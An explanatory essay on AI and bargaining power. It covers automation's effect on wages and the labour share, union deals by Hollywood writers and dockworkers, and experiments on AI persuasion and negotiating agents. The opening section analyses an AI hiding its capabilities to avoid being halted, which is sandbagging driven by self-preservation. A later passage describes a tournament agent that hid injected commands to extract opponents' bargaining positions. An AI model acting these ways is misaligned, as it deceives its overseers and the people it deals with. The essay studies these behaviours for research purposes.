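Mohseni's analysis of AI systems that hide their abilities shows why an offer to reward a system for revealing them depends on whether the system expects the promise to be kept. Suppose people would halt a system if they knew how capable it was, and the system values continuing to run at 100. If evaluators detect concealment 30 per cent of the time, hiding is worth 70 to the system, or 60 after subtracting 10 for the drawbacks of hiding. The company then offers a reward that the system values at 100 if it reveals its abilities and accepts being halted. If the system thinks the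 company has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the offer is worth 50 and the system keeps hiding. If it thinks the chance is 70 per cent, the offer is worth 70 and it accepts.

The company can make the offer more attractive by raising the reward, getting better at detecting concealment or becoming more trustworthy. For instance, it could give the money to an independent trustee legally bound to spend it as agreed. Mohseni also advises against halting AI systems for capability alone, since that rule makes hiding worthwhile.

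An AI model's answer to an offer is hard to interpret. It may refuse because the reward is too small, because it doesn't believe the company or because it has nothing to reveal. It may also accept because its training taught it to agree with people. Developers often test models in invented situations, so a model may reasonably suspect that the offer is another test. Researchers studying whether models can make deals therefore need to measure whether a model believes an offer separately from whether it accepts.

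Keeping promises to AI systems while they are weak might help people learn how to make such deals. By itself, this doesn't ensure that the systems will keep their own promises once they are powerful, because a system that remembered fair treatment could still gain by breaking them. Goldstein notes that people often cooperate by treating others as others have treated them, but both sides must recognise what counts as equivalent treatment. It isn't obvious what an AI system would consider a fair return for having been preserved.

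### Tests of whether promises would hold

Researchers could learn more from history by recording whether stronger parties kept their agreements, as well as how harsh the terms were. For each treaty, they could compare how much the stronger side's power grew with how many years passed before it broke a major term. They could also check whether promises lasted longer when an outside power could punish a breach, or when the weaker side controlled something valuable. Such a study would test safeguards that might also hold AI to its agreements, although all its cases would involve humans who still needed other humans.

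Experiments on AI models could test built-in promises more directly. One team could train some models to keep an agreement and others to break it once they gained an advantage, without telling a second team which were which. If the second team could reliably identify the models trained to break the agreement, even after further training and in successor models, people would have some reason to trust inspection. Missing a few would be a serious warning, because people might get only one chance to rely on the result.

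Researchers could make real offers to models, varying the size of the reward and the strength of the proof that the company would pay. If models revealed more when the proof was stronger, that would suggest that the offer's credibility affected their decisions. If their answers changed only with the wording, we would learn little from their acceptances about whether they could bargain.

Governments and companies could also test whether people can still halt AI development. A planned shutdown of a large training run would show how long it took, who had to cooperate and whether other developers carried on. Mohseni's advice to set binding terms early assumes that the threat of a halt is real, and repeating the shutdowns would show whether a halt was becoming harder to carry out.

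## What automation has done to workers' bargaining power so far

Employers have been replacing workers with machines for more than two centuries, so economists can already study the effect on bargaining. In the earlier example of a worker and a firm, the wage fell when the firm bought a machine. But the firm may not need to buy one, because it has a stronger position in pay negotiations if the worker knows that it could.

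### How the option to automate lowers pay

Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, model this threat. Both are economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. In their model, firms and workers take time to find each other. An earlier version of the paper, *Robots or Workers?* (2021), sets out what happens in each quarter:

1. Some jobs end, and some firms still have vacancies they failed to fill in the previous quarter.
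2. Each firm with an old vacancy learns how much it would cost to automate the job. If the cost is low enough, it installs a robot and withdraws the vacancy.
3. Firms advertise the remaining vacancies, and unemployed people apply for them.
4. When a firm finds a suitable worker, the two bargain over the wage and split the surplus equally.
5. A firm that hires nobody keeps its vacancy and may automate it in the next quarter.

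The last step strengthens the firm's position in step 4, because a firm that can't agree on a wage may be able to use a robot later. Suppose again that a worker and a firm produce 100 together, and that without a deal the worker gets 20 and the firm 50. They split the surplus of 30 equally, so the wage is 35. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the firm can automate the job next quarter and get 70 instead of 50, having no deal is worth 54 to the firm (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70). The surplus shrinks to 26 and the wage falls to 33. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, the wage falls to 30. In both cases the worker still gets the job and the firm has not bought a robot.

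The option to automate also benefits workers. It makes vacancies more valuable, so firms create more of them, and people fill many of them. In Leduc and Liu's main model, cheaper automation therefore lowers unemployment as well as wages. The fall in unemployment depends on hiring being slow and costly. When they made it easier for firms and workers to find each other, cheaper automation raised unemployment instead.

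The threat is greatest when the economy is booming. Workers can normally demand more then because firms struggle to find staff, but that is also when robots are most worth buying. *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023), another model of bargaining and automation, likewise finds that workers are stronger when jobs are plentiful. Leduc and Liu's result suggests that automation takes away some of that advantage.

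### How large the effect is

Leduc and Liu fitted their model to American data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. In the 2021 version, the number of vacancies per unemployed person varies about 37 times as much as wages do, which matches the data. Without the automation threat, it varies only nine times as much as wages.

Almost all of this difference comes from vacancies and unemployment, which swing about four times as much when firms can automate. Wages vary only about 3 per cent less. The model is therefore stronger evidence that the threat of automation amplifies booms and slumps in hiring than that it greatly reduces pay.

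The estimate also depends on how the model is set up. In the 2021 version of *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, removing the threat cuts the ratio of 37 by about three-quarters. A published summary of the 2023 version gives a reduction of only 36 per cent. If firms in the 2021 model can automate filled jobs instead of vacancies, the ratio falls from 37 to 16. This variant may be closer to what many people in work fear, since AI could replace them.

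Leduc and Liu's article *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019) allows a rough upper limit on how much the threat of automation has lowered the level of wages, though it gives no direct figure. It reports that the American labour share, the part of income paid to workers, fell from about 63 per cent in 2000 to 56 per cent in 2018. In its model, the share would have been about 59.5 per cent if automation had stayed at its long-run average, so automation would account for half of the fall.

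For the same output, pay would be about 6 per cent higher with a labour share of 59.5 per cent than with one of 56 per cent. But in the model, less automation would also have meant lower productivity, so wages would have been less than 6 per cent higher. The 6 per cent figure includes the effects of both the robots that firms installed and those they could have installed but did not.

The main weakness of these estimates is that Leduc and Liu inferred the threat of automation from the behaviour of the whole economy rather than observing it, so some of what they attribute to automation might have another cause. The 2023 version adds a more direct test using 15 American industries. When computer equipment became cheaper, vacancies rose more in the industries where more work could be automated. That supports the model's account of hiring, but it doesn't show that workers in those industries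 accepted lower pay.

### Evidence from workers under threat

Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, compared workers' pay using an American survey and an index of how easily each occupation could be automated. Workers in jobs that were easier to automate earned less, even where employers had not adopted the technology, and their pay rose less with experience in the occupation. However, these jobs may differ from others in ways the survey doesn't record, and those differences could also lower pay.

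Arnoud found a larger effect in labour markets with stronger unions. Byambasuren's *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (2025) seems to find the opposite in Germany. In East Germany, exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs, but only in areas with weaker unions. Byambasuren also estimates that workers at an average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of each extra euro they produce.

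Both results could be right. A union that has won high wages gives its members more to lose when a machine becomes available. In the example, a worker who earns 35 can lose up to 15 before their wage falls to the 20 they could earn elsewhere, while a worker who already earns 20 has nothing to lose. But a strong union may be able to stop the employer from using the machine as a threat. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the union bargains only over pay or also over how the employer uses technology.

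Studies of robots that firms did install also disagree about pay. Leduc and Liu cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that robots installed between 1990 and 2007 reduced average wages by 0.8 per cent in the parts of the United States exposed to them, compared with unexposed areas. They also cite Graetz and Michaels, who studied 17 countries over a similar period and found that robots raised wages, though by much less than productivity. In both studies, workers' share of what they produced would have fallen.

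### The lowest labour share since 1947

Workers' share of US output has fallen from 63.9 per cent in early 2000, according to Popular Information, to about 53 per cent in 2026. In September 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a second-quarter share of 52.8 per cent, the lowest since its series began in 1947. It had first estimated 52.9 per cent, according to GDN Online. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports 53.0 per cent for the third quarter, which the bureau again called the lowest on record. The bureau must therefore have revised the second-quarter figure upwards. These revisions are small compared with the decline since 2000.

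Tabarrok's objection that official figures miss benefits such as health insurance doesn't apply to this series, which counts benefits as well as wages.

Pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If the share drops from 63.9 to 52.8 per cent, hourly pay still rises as long as output per hour grows by more than 21 per cent. At 1.5 per cent a year, the average rate between 2007 and 2019, output per hour would grow by 47 per cent in 26 years. Pay would then rise by about 22 per cent, compared with 47 per cent if the share had stayed constant. This calculation adjusts pay and output for inflation with the same price index, but the prices workers pay in shops may rise faster.

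The latest figures follow this pattern. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent, while hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job-search company Indeed, suggests that early gains from AI may be helping companies produce more with about the same amount of labour. It also mentions other possible reasons, such as better use of existing staff.

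*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that more automation would raise average wages even as it reduced the labour share. However, like Restrepo's model, it assumes that wages match what workers add to output. In Leduc and Liu's model, workers earn less than that because finding another job is costly, and an employer who could use a robot instead can take advantage of this.

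### Technology, unions and market power

Economists disagree about how much of the fall in the labour share is due to technology. Brent Neiman, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks technology matters more than weaker unions because the share fell in countries with and without strong unions. He and Loukas Karabarbounis studied 59 countries from the mid-1970s onwards. They attributed about half of the decline to firms using more investment goods, such as computers and machinery, as these became cheaper.

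Leduc and Liu cite a study by David Autor and Anna Salomons of 28 industries in 18 developed countries, which found that automation reduced the labour share, especially after 2000, but did not reduce employment. American factories that invested more in automation had larger gains in productivity and larger falls in the labour share.

Economists who blame the fall in the labour share on weaker bargaining power point to changes that would have hurt workers even without new machines. Alan Krueger, a Princeton economist, listed falling union membership, outsourcing, and contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. According to *Back to the Surplus* (2022), Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers also see workers' loss of bargaining power as a leading cause.

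Another explanation is that large companies have gained the power to charge higher prices, which is hard to distinguish from weaker bargaining by workers. Suppose a firm sells a product for 100 and pays 60 of that in wages, and wages then fall to 55. An economist could say that the firm now charges more relative to its costs or that its workers have lost bargaining power, and the firm's accounts would fit either description.

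Neiman's comparison is good evidence that the decline of unions in a few countries doesn't fully explain the fall in the labour share. But weaker bargaining power could still be a cause, because cheaper machines could have weakened workers everywhere, including those in unions. In Leduc and Liu's model, for example, technology lowers the labour share partly by giving employers a better alternative to hiring, which strengthens their bargaining position. It makes little sense to divide that effect between technology and bargaining.

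Their model also can't easily separate the effects of automation from those of offshoring, or moving work abroad. They expect the threat of offshoring to affect wages much as the threat of automation does, and another group of economists has found that offshoring was an important cause of the fall in the American labour share. Some of the model's estimated effect of automation may therefore be due to offshoring.

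Whatever the cause, most of the fall in the labour share came before generative AI, the kind that writes text and computer code. About 70 per cent of the fall between 2000 and 2026 had happened by 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. AI might explain some of the most recent drop, but testing this requires comparing workers who are exposed to it with workers who are not.

### Pay in jobs exposed to AI

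In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared pay between 2015 and 2025 in occupations highly exposed to AI and in other occupations. They scored 321 occupations using records of how people use Claude, and called an occupation highly exposed if people used Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance.

They report that inflation-adjusted pay in the exposed occupations grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly after 2023. This means that average pay in those occupations was about 6.5 per cent lower in 2023 to 2025 than it would have been if it had grown as much as pay in other occupations since the 2015 to 2022 period. It is not a gap in yearly growth. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) summed up the finding as workers keeping their jobs but earning less.

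This evidence is weak. Only 11 of the 321 occupations count as highly exposed, and the result depends heavily on the cutoff Edlich and Slok chose. When the cutoff was use of Claude for only 40 per cent of an occupation's tasks, the gap shrank to 1.9 per cent. At 60 per cent, it was 1.7 per cent and no longer statistically significant. If AI were holding down pay, the effect should be largest in the most exposed occupations, but it is smallest there.

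| Share of tasks required to count as highly exposed | Estimated gap in pay |
|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 6.7 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 1.7 per cent, not significant |

The gap could also have begun before ChatGPT. If pay in the 11 occupations had fallen behind by a steady 1.2 per cent a year since 2015, with no change in 2023, the same method would give a gap of about 6.6 per cent. Edlich and Slok accept that the recovery from the pandemic may also have affected their results.

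The figures for individual occupations look less alarming. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay rose in four of the 11 occupations, including customer service representatives, who make up nearly half of the workers. It fell by 6.1 per cent for computer programmers. Average real pay across all 11, weighted by the number of workers, rose by about 0.8 per cent.

The largest effect in the paper is a 24.3 per cent fall for exposed service workers, with childcare workers and police officers given as examples. But people used Claude for only about 1 per cent of childcare workers' tasks and 12 per cent of police officers'. Official statistics class only one of the 11 occupations, medical transcription, as a service job, so this figure is very weak evidence about service workers in general.

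Edlich and Slok found no significant effect on employment, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out anything from a fall of about 21 per cent to a rise of 11 per cent. The number of programmers fell by 17 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and the number of data entry workers by 14 per cent.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Indeed's data show advertised pay rising faster in jobs more exposed to AI. Edlich and Slok also cite a study by the accounting firm PwC of over a billion job advertisements, which found faster growth in pay and jobs where AI supports human expertise than where it lets less skilled people do the work. But advertisements cover only the jobs that employers are trying to fill, so if a company stops hiring junior staff, the average pay in its advertisements rises even if nobody gets a raise.

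The measures of exposure are also unreliable. Apollo itself has warned that they differ most for the jobs people consider at risk. In Edlich and Slok's data, people used Claude for 75 per cent of a computer programmer's tasks but only 29 per cent of a software developer's, though the two jobs overlap heavily. Real pay fell for programmers and rose slightly for developers, so putting both in the same group would have changed the comparison.

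The data don't yet show clearly whether AI has lowered pay, but the threat of being replaced could still have an effect. If workers in every occupation have read that AI will take their jobs, they may all be more cautious about asking for a raise, and a comparison between occupations would miss any effect common to all of them.

### What Hollywood writers won

Unions can bargain over technology as well as pay. In May 2023, about 11,500 American film and television writers began a 148-day strike, partly over AI. They withheld scripts, which stopped late-night shows at once and other productions as finished scripts ran out. The studios could withhold work and wait for the writers to run out of savings. In July, actors also went on strike, halting most of the remaining productions.

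Under the resulting agreement, a studio can't treat text produced by AI as a writer's work or require a writer to use AI. It must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. The writers also won higher pay and a minimum number of writers on many series.

The rules on AI work partly by making automation less profitable. Without them, a studio could have used a chatbot to write a poor first draft and then paid a writer a lower fee to rewrite it. Under the agreement, the chatbot's draft doesn't reduce the writer's credit or pay, so the studio saves much less. In terms of Leduc and Liu's model, the union reduced what the employer could gain from a robot.

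The writers had strong leverage because AI in 2023 could not write a good television series. They used that leverage to win rules for a time when AI might write one. But the agreement lasted only three years, so the studios could reopen these terms once AI had improved. It also left open whether companies could train AI on writers' scripts. Companies outside the agreement could still make films with AI and compete for the same audience.

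### What dockworkers won

In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. These ports handle roughly half of the country's seaborne container trade, and ships could not easily go elsewhere. The government could have asked a court to order the dockworkers back to work for 80 days, but President Biden declined. After three days, the employers raised their offer from a pay increase of nearly 50 per cent over six years to one of about 62 per cent.

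The two sides put off negotiating over automation until January 2025, when they reached an agreement without another strike. The contract, which runs until 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and protects jobs when ports bring in partly automated equipment.

The ban matters more because the pay rise was so large, taking the top basic rate from $39 an hour to $63. A machine that did the same work for $50 an hour would have cost more than a worker at the old rate but would cost less at the new one. Leontief warned about this problem when he argued against making labour more expensive. The dockworkers partly avoided it by bargaining over machines as well as wages.

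The dockworkers could do this because they acted together and controlled something many other businesses needed. If each port had bargained separately, shippers could have sent their cargo to whichever port settled first. The ban also protects the dockworkers' leverage, since a strike costs employers much less if cranes can run without them. But it protects people who already have these jobs, and other people pay for it if shipping costs more.

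### Unions without a strike to threaten

Most American workers can't copy the writers or the dockworkers, because only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers belong to a union. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, wants workers to have a say before employers introduce AI, and stronger rights to bargain collectively. These proposals would help more workers to organise, but to have bargaining power those workers would still need to be able to withhold something their employers need.

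Other proposals rely on the law instead of strikes. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, backed bills in California that would have required a trained human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. The legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but the governor vetoed both. Drivers can't strike against a company that employs no drivers, so the union had to rely on political influence, as Leontief's voting horses would have.

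### From some automation to most work

The evidence so far comes from an economy where machines were a fairly poor substitute for most workers. Leduc and Liu assume that running a robot costs 98 per cent of the value of what it produces, which leaves the firm a profit of only 2 per cent. Even this weak alternative to hiring lowers wages in their model. AI that did the same work at a tenth of the cost would give employers a far stronger alternative, but we can't simply scale up the estimated effect on wages, because a firm with a good enough alternative stops hiring altogether.

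Lower wages could delay this, as Leontief pointed out. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) includes this effect in a model of automation but finds that wages could fall close to the cost of the AI that could replace the workers. People would then keep their jobs, but whether they could live on their wages would depend on prices and scarce resources, which also matter in the long-run models of wages.

The union agreements likewise show what people can win while an employer still needs them. Both groups could stop most of their industry's work, and neither has yet had to defend its terms when AI could do nearly all of its members' jobs. The dockworkers' next negotiations, in 2030, may be a better test if port machinery has improved enough by then for employers to withstand a strike.

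Researchers could measure the threat of automation more directly by following companies that gain access to the same AI system at different times. They would compare pay rises for workers whose employers could automate their jobs but hadn't with pay rises for similar workers whose employers didn't yet have access. Smaller rises in the first group would be much stronger evidence of lost bargaining power than the national labour share, which many other things affect.

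## Whether people can negotiate well against AI systems, or through them

The capacity argument depends on people still negotiating competently when the other side is an AI system or uses one. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by having AI models argue with people, bargain with them and trade on their behalf.

An AI system could have several advantages in these negotiations that are distinct from leverage. It may be more persuasive or use better tactics, handle far more deals than a person can, and know more about the other side.

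### Persuasion against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of persuasion, with four experiments and almost 7,000 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

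The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversations did. The AI models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary people did.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by only one point, which could be chance. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters.

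Without that restriction, the AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

In another experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with control conversations, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised an extra 21.3 pence.

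When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again months later, the AI models' effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and any effect on donations was no longer detectable.

The participants in these experiments also had little to lose and no terms of their own to defend. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested.

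### Business students against GPT-5

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students bargain with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a business school negotiation course. In one exercise, the student tried to sell a property to GPT-5. Each side knew what it would get without a deal but not what the other would get. In the 68 sessions they analysed, students won 39.7 per cent of the surplus on average and GPT-5 won 60.3 per cent. Students always played the seller, so the role may explain some of the gap.

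The students did better when they negotiated a job offer, which had several terms to settle. They won 53.8 per cent of the surplus across 40 sessions, but their lead over GPT-5 was small enough to be due to chance. They had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had extra software to help it track the other side's preferences and plan each round.

Other studies are more favorable to people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) tested 216 people and several AI models in the same trading game. Groups of people and groups of language models made similar total gains. *LLM Rationalis?* compares people with four models, including in situations where one side had more power. People adapted to the situation, while the models made extreme demands regardless of their leverage, and more capable models did no better.

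That last result conflicts with *PieArena*, where some models negotiated much better than others. The tasks differed, so both findings could be right. But people probably can't count on models staying this inflexible, because many of the weaker models improved considerably when Zhu, Cui and colleagues added planning software.

### Tactics in a tournament of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can carry out a task, such as negotiating a sale, without a person directing each step. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for such agents, which then bargained with one another over a chair, a rental contract and a job. Every agent used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions. The early version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and Walsh, in *The surprising power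 of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that the published version covers more than 180,000.

Agents told to be friendly and sympathetic reached more deals but won less per deal than colder agents. Agents told to be dominant won more per deal. The best all-round agent worked out its own priorities, its limits and what the other side might want before making any offer.

Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal. Someone with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side is rude, so skill matters less for the stronger side.

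### What skill is worth when there is little to divide

Suppose a woman owns a property that is worth $400,000 to her to keep. The most a buyer will pay depends on what similar properties cost elsewhere. The table compares what she gets if she negotiates as well as the average student did against GPT-5, if she splits the surplus equally (as in the Nash bargaining solution), and if she negotiates perfectly.

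| Most the buyer will pay | Surplus | Average student | Equal split | Perfect negotiator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $439,700 | $450,000 | $500,000 |
| $410,000 | $10,000 | $403,970 | $405,000 | $410,000 |
| $390,000 | none, so no sale | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

In the first row, the student's weaker bargaining costs her $10,300 compared with an equal split. If the buyer then finds a similar property for $410,000, even a perfect negotiator loses $90,000. In the last row, the buyer can get anything the seller offers more cheaply elsewhere, so even perfect skill leaves her no better off than she would be without a deal. A worker is in this position if an AI system does the same job for less.

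When a deal has several terms, skill can also help the two sides find more of the possible joint gain. In another of *PieArena*'s job negotiations, pairs of students found 87 per cent of that gain on average, while two copies of GPT-5 found 96 per cent. But skill does not raise the maximum, which depends on what each side has to offer.

A skilled negotiator can do more damage by persuading someone to accept a deal that is worse than no deal. The seller in the last row might sell for $390,000 if a buyer convinced her that prices were about to collapse. Persuasion can also change how much leverage people have. If AI systems or their owners talked voters out of demanding a public share in AI companies, people would enter later negotiations with less to withhold. The experiments on political opinion are therefore relevant to bargaining, even though no one in them negotiated.

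### Agents that buy and sell for people

People could send their own AI agents to negotiate with AI systems for them. *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and agreed on sales without asking for approval. In the market run for real, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

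Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

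People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference small enough to be chance. But a survey of so few people could easily have missed a modest preference for the better agent.

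In Anthropic's experiment, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to the prices it got. The choice of model mattered much more, which suggests that good instructions may not make up for a cheap agent. However, the participants were volunteers from an AI company trading unwanted belongings with colleagues, and Anthropic didn't test how well they would have done by haggling for themselves.

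*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how nine models bargained in simulated sales of real products, including cars and homes. Weaker agents did worse here too. Buyers with weak agents paid about 2 per cent more, and sellers with weak agents earned about 9.5 per cent less, than in a market where both sides used a strong model. Some agents broke their instructions. The worst, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its buyer's budget in almost 12 per cent of cases. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that had $500 to spend on an iPhone and agreed to pay $900. Those models are now old, and even among them the stronger ones overspent much less often.

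### Speed and the number of deals

Speed can matter even if an AI system is no better than a person in any single conversation. In *Project Deal*, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku, a large difference given that participants in the real market averaged about five purchases and sales each.

Companies can also use AI agents to negotiate deals that used to be too small to be worth negotiating. Vaccaro and colleagues report that in 2022 Walmart began using software to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. Suppose a company has 10,000 contracts worth $5,000 each and could save 3 per cent, or $150, on each by negotiating. It would lose money by paying a human negotiator $400 per contract, but with an AI agent that costs $5 per contract, it could negotiate all of them and save $1.45 million after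 costs.

The suppliers have the same skill and alternatives as before, but they now face a hard bargainer over sums that nobody used to dispute. Each loses too little to justify paying a lawyer. But they could each pay $5 for an agent of their own, so cheap bargaining could also help the weaker side.

Limiting the length of messages or requiring a day's wait before signing might also help people who bargain for themselves, since limits on speed and length removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters. *PieArena* gives some reason for doubt, because GPT-5 beat the students on price even though negotiations could last only six rounds.

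### Knowledge of the other side

A negotiator who knows the other side's limit can offer barely more than that. If the buyer in the property example learned that the seller would accept anything above $400,000, it could offer $401,000 and refuse to go higher, even if it was willing to pay $500,000. The surplus would still be $100,000, but the seller would probably get very little of it.

AI agents can be careless with this information. In the simulated sales, some buyers' agents revealed a large budget when the seller asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Sellers then asked for more than the list price, and the agents paid it. Buyers with the smallest budgets got discounts almost 9 percentage points larger than buyers with the biggest budgets, partly because a buyer with little money can only afford to buy at a large discount.

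Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a trick that would rarely work on people. One of the agents that won the most value in the tournament hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. A person would probably recognise such a message as improper, but language models tend to follow instructions. The agent's opponents rated dealing with it among the worst experiences in the tournament, so the trick might work less well in a market where people could refuse to deal with that agent again.

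Using an agent can therefore improve someone's tactics while exposing their private information. An agent needs to know the lowest price its user will accept, and in *Project Deal* Claude collected this kind of information from people on both sides of the market. A company that ran such a market could know everyone's limits. If it also traded there, or sold what it knew, its customers would be bargaining against parties who knew their limits.

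### Expert help for everyone

At best, agents could give ordinary people the kind of expert help that only large companies and rich individuals can now afford. For a few dollars, a tenant could have an agent read the lease, compare local rents and negotiate with the landlord. If both sides used equally good agents, neither would have an advantage in skill, and how they split the gains would depend mainly on each side's alternatives to the deal. Many people would gain, because they now accept the first offer or don't know what they could ask for. In *Project Deal*, 46 per cent of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

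AI agents could also make it easier to bargain as a group. Suppose 500 tenants of one landlord could each save $360 a year by refusing a rent increase together. The group would save $180,000 a year, but a tenant who spent 1,000 hours organising it alone would save only $360 of that. Agents could do most of the organising by asking tenants what they wanted, drafting a joint demand and telling everyone how many had signed. Each tenant could promise to refuse the increase only if 400 others did, so nobody would risk refusing alone.

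This would help workers or towns that compete to supply the same thing and weaken their position by undercutting each other. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals. But the landlord could use agents too, perhaps to find wavering tenants and offer each a private discount to leave the group. The tenants' refusal would also work only because empty flats cost the landlord money, and workers lose that kind of leverage once AI can replace them.

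### Whose agent it is, and who can afford the best

An AI agent may serve the company that made it as well as the person who uses it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could influence contests of persuasion by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Developers would have this power even if everyone had equal access to the same model. A shopping agent might similarly favour sellers that pay its developer.

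*Project Deal* suggests that users could find it hard to detect a disloyal agent. If people don't notice when a weak agent costs them $2 or $3 on a $20 item, they probably wouldn't notice an agent that gave away the same amount on purpose. The problem is more serious if people need AI representatives to bargain with AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals. People would then have to trust that their representatives were loyal, which is a form of the alignment problem.

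Better agents will probably also cost more. Suppose a better agent costs an extra $1 per deal and wins an extra $2.50 from somebody with a basic one. Each side is better off paying, whatever the other does. If both pay, their advantages cancel out and each is $1 worse off than if neither had, while the developer collects $2. Those who can't afford the extra dollar lose $2.50 on every deal with someone who pays it.

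A public service or a union could provide a good agent to people who can't afford one. Competition among developers may also narrow the gap. In *PieArena*, planning software helped weaker models much more than the strongest ones, so a cheap model with good software might be enough for most everyday deals. These remedies would make bargaining fairer between people with similar alternatives.

### Experiments that would separate skill from leverage

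*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) separately varies the model's strength, the company that made it and its instructions, then compares the results with what game theory predicts for rational players. Researchers could help to settle the question by adding people to such a study and also varying each side's alternatives to a deal.

In the property example, all sellers would face the same AI buyer, which would be willing to pay $500,000 to some and only $410,000 to others. Sellers would bargain alone, with an AI adviser or through an agent. If AI help raised the seller's share of the surplus from 40 to 50 per cent, it would be worth $10,000 when the buyer's limit was $500,000 but only $1,000 when it was $410,000. The capacity argument would gain support if skilled sellers regularly got good terms even when the buyer had an excellent alternative.

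Researchers could measure the AI's other advantages separately by limiting its speed and message length in some sessions and letting it see the seller's past sales in others. They could also repeat *Project Deal* with some participants haggling for themselves. Afterwards, they could show everyone what other people got for the same item and find out whether participants would switch agents after seeing the difference.

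To test loyalty, researchers could secretly reward some agents for steering users towards a particular seller. They would then check whether the users, or an independent auditor with access to the transcripts, could identify those agents.

Group bargaining needs a trial outside the laboratory. Researchers could offer an AI organiser to some groups of tenants or freelance workers, a human organiser to others and no help to the rest. They would record how many people joined and what terms each group won. They would also need to record how many members stayed when the other side offered them private deals, since a group that breaks up has no more leverage than its members had alone.
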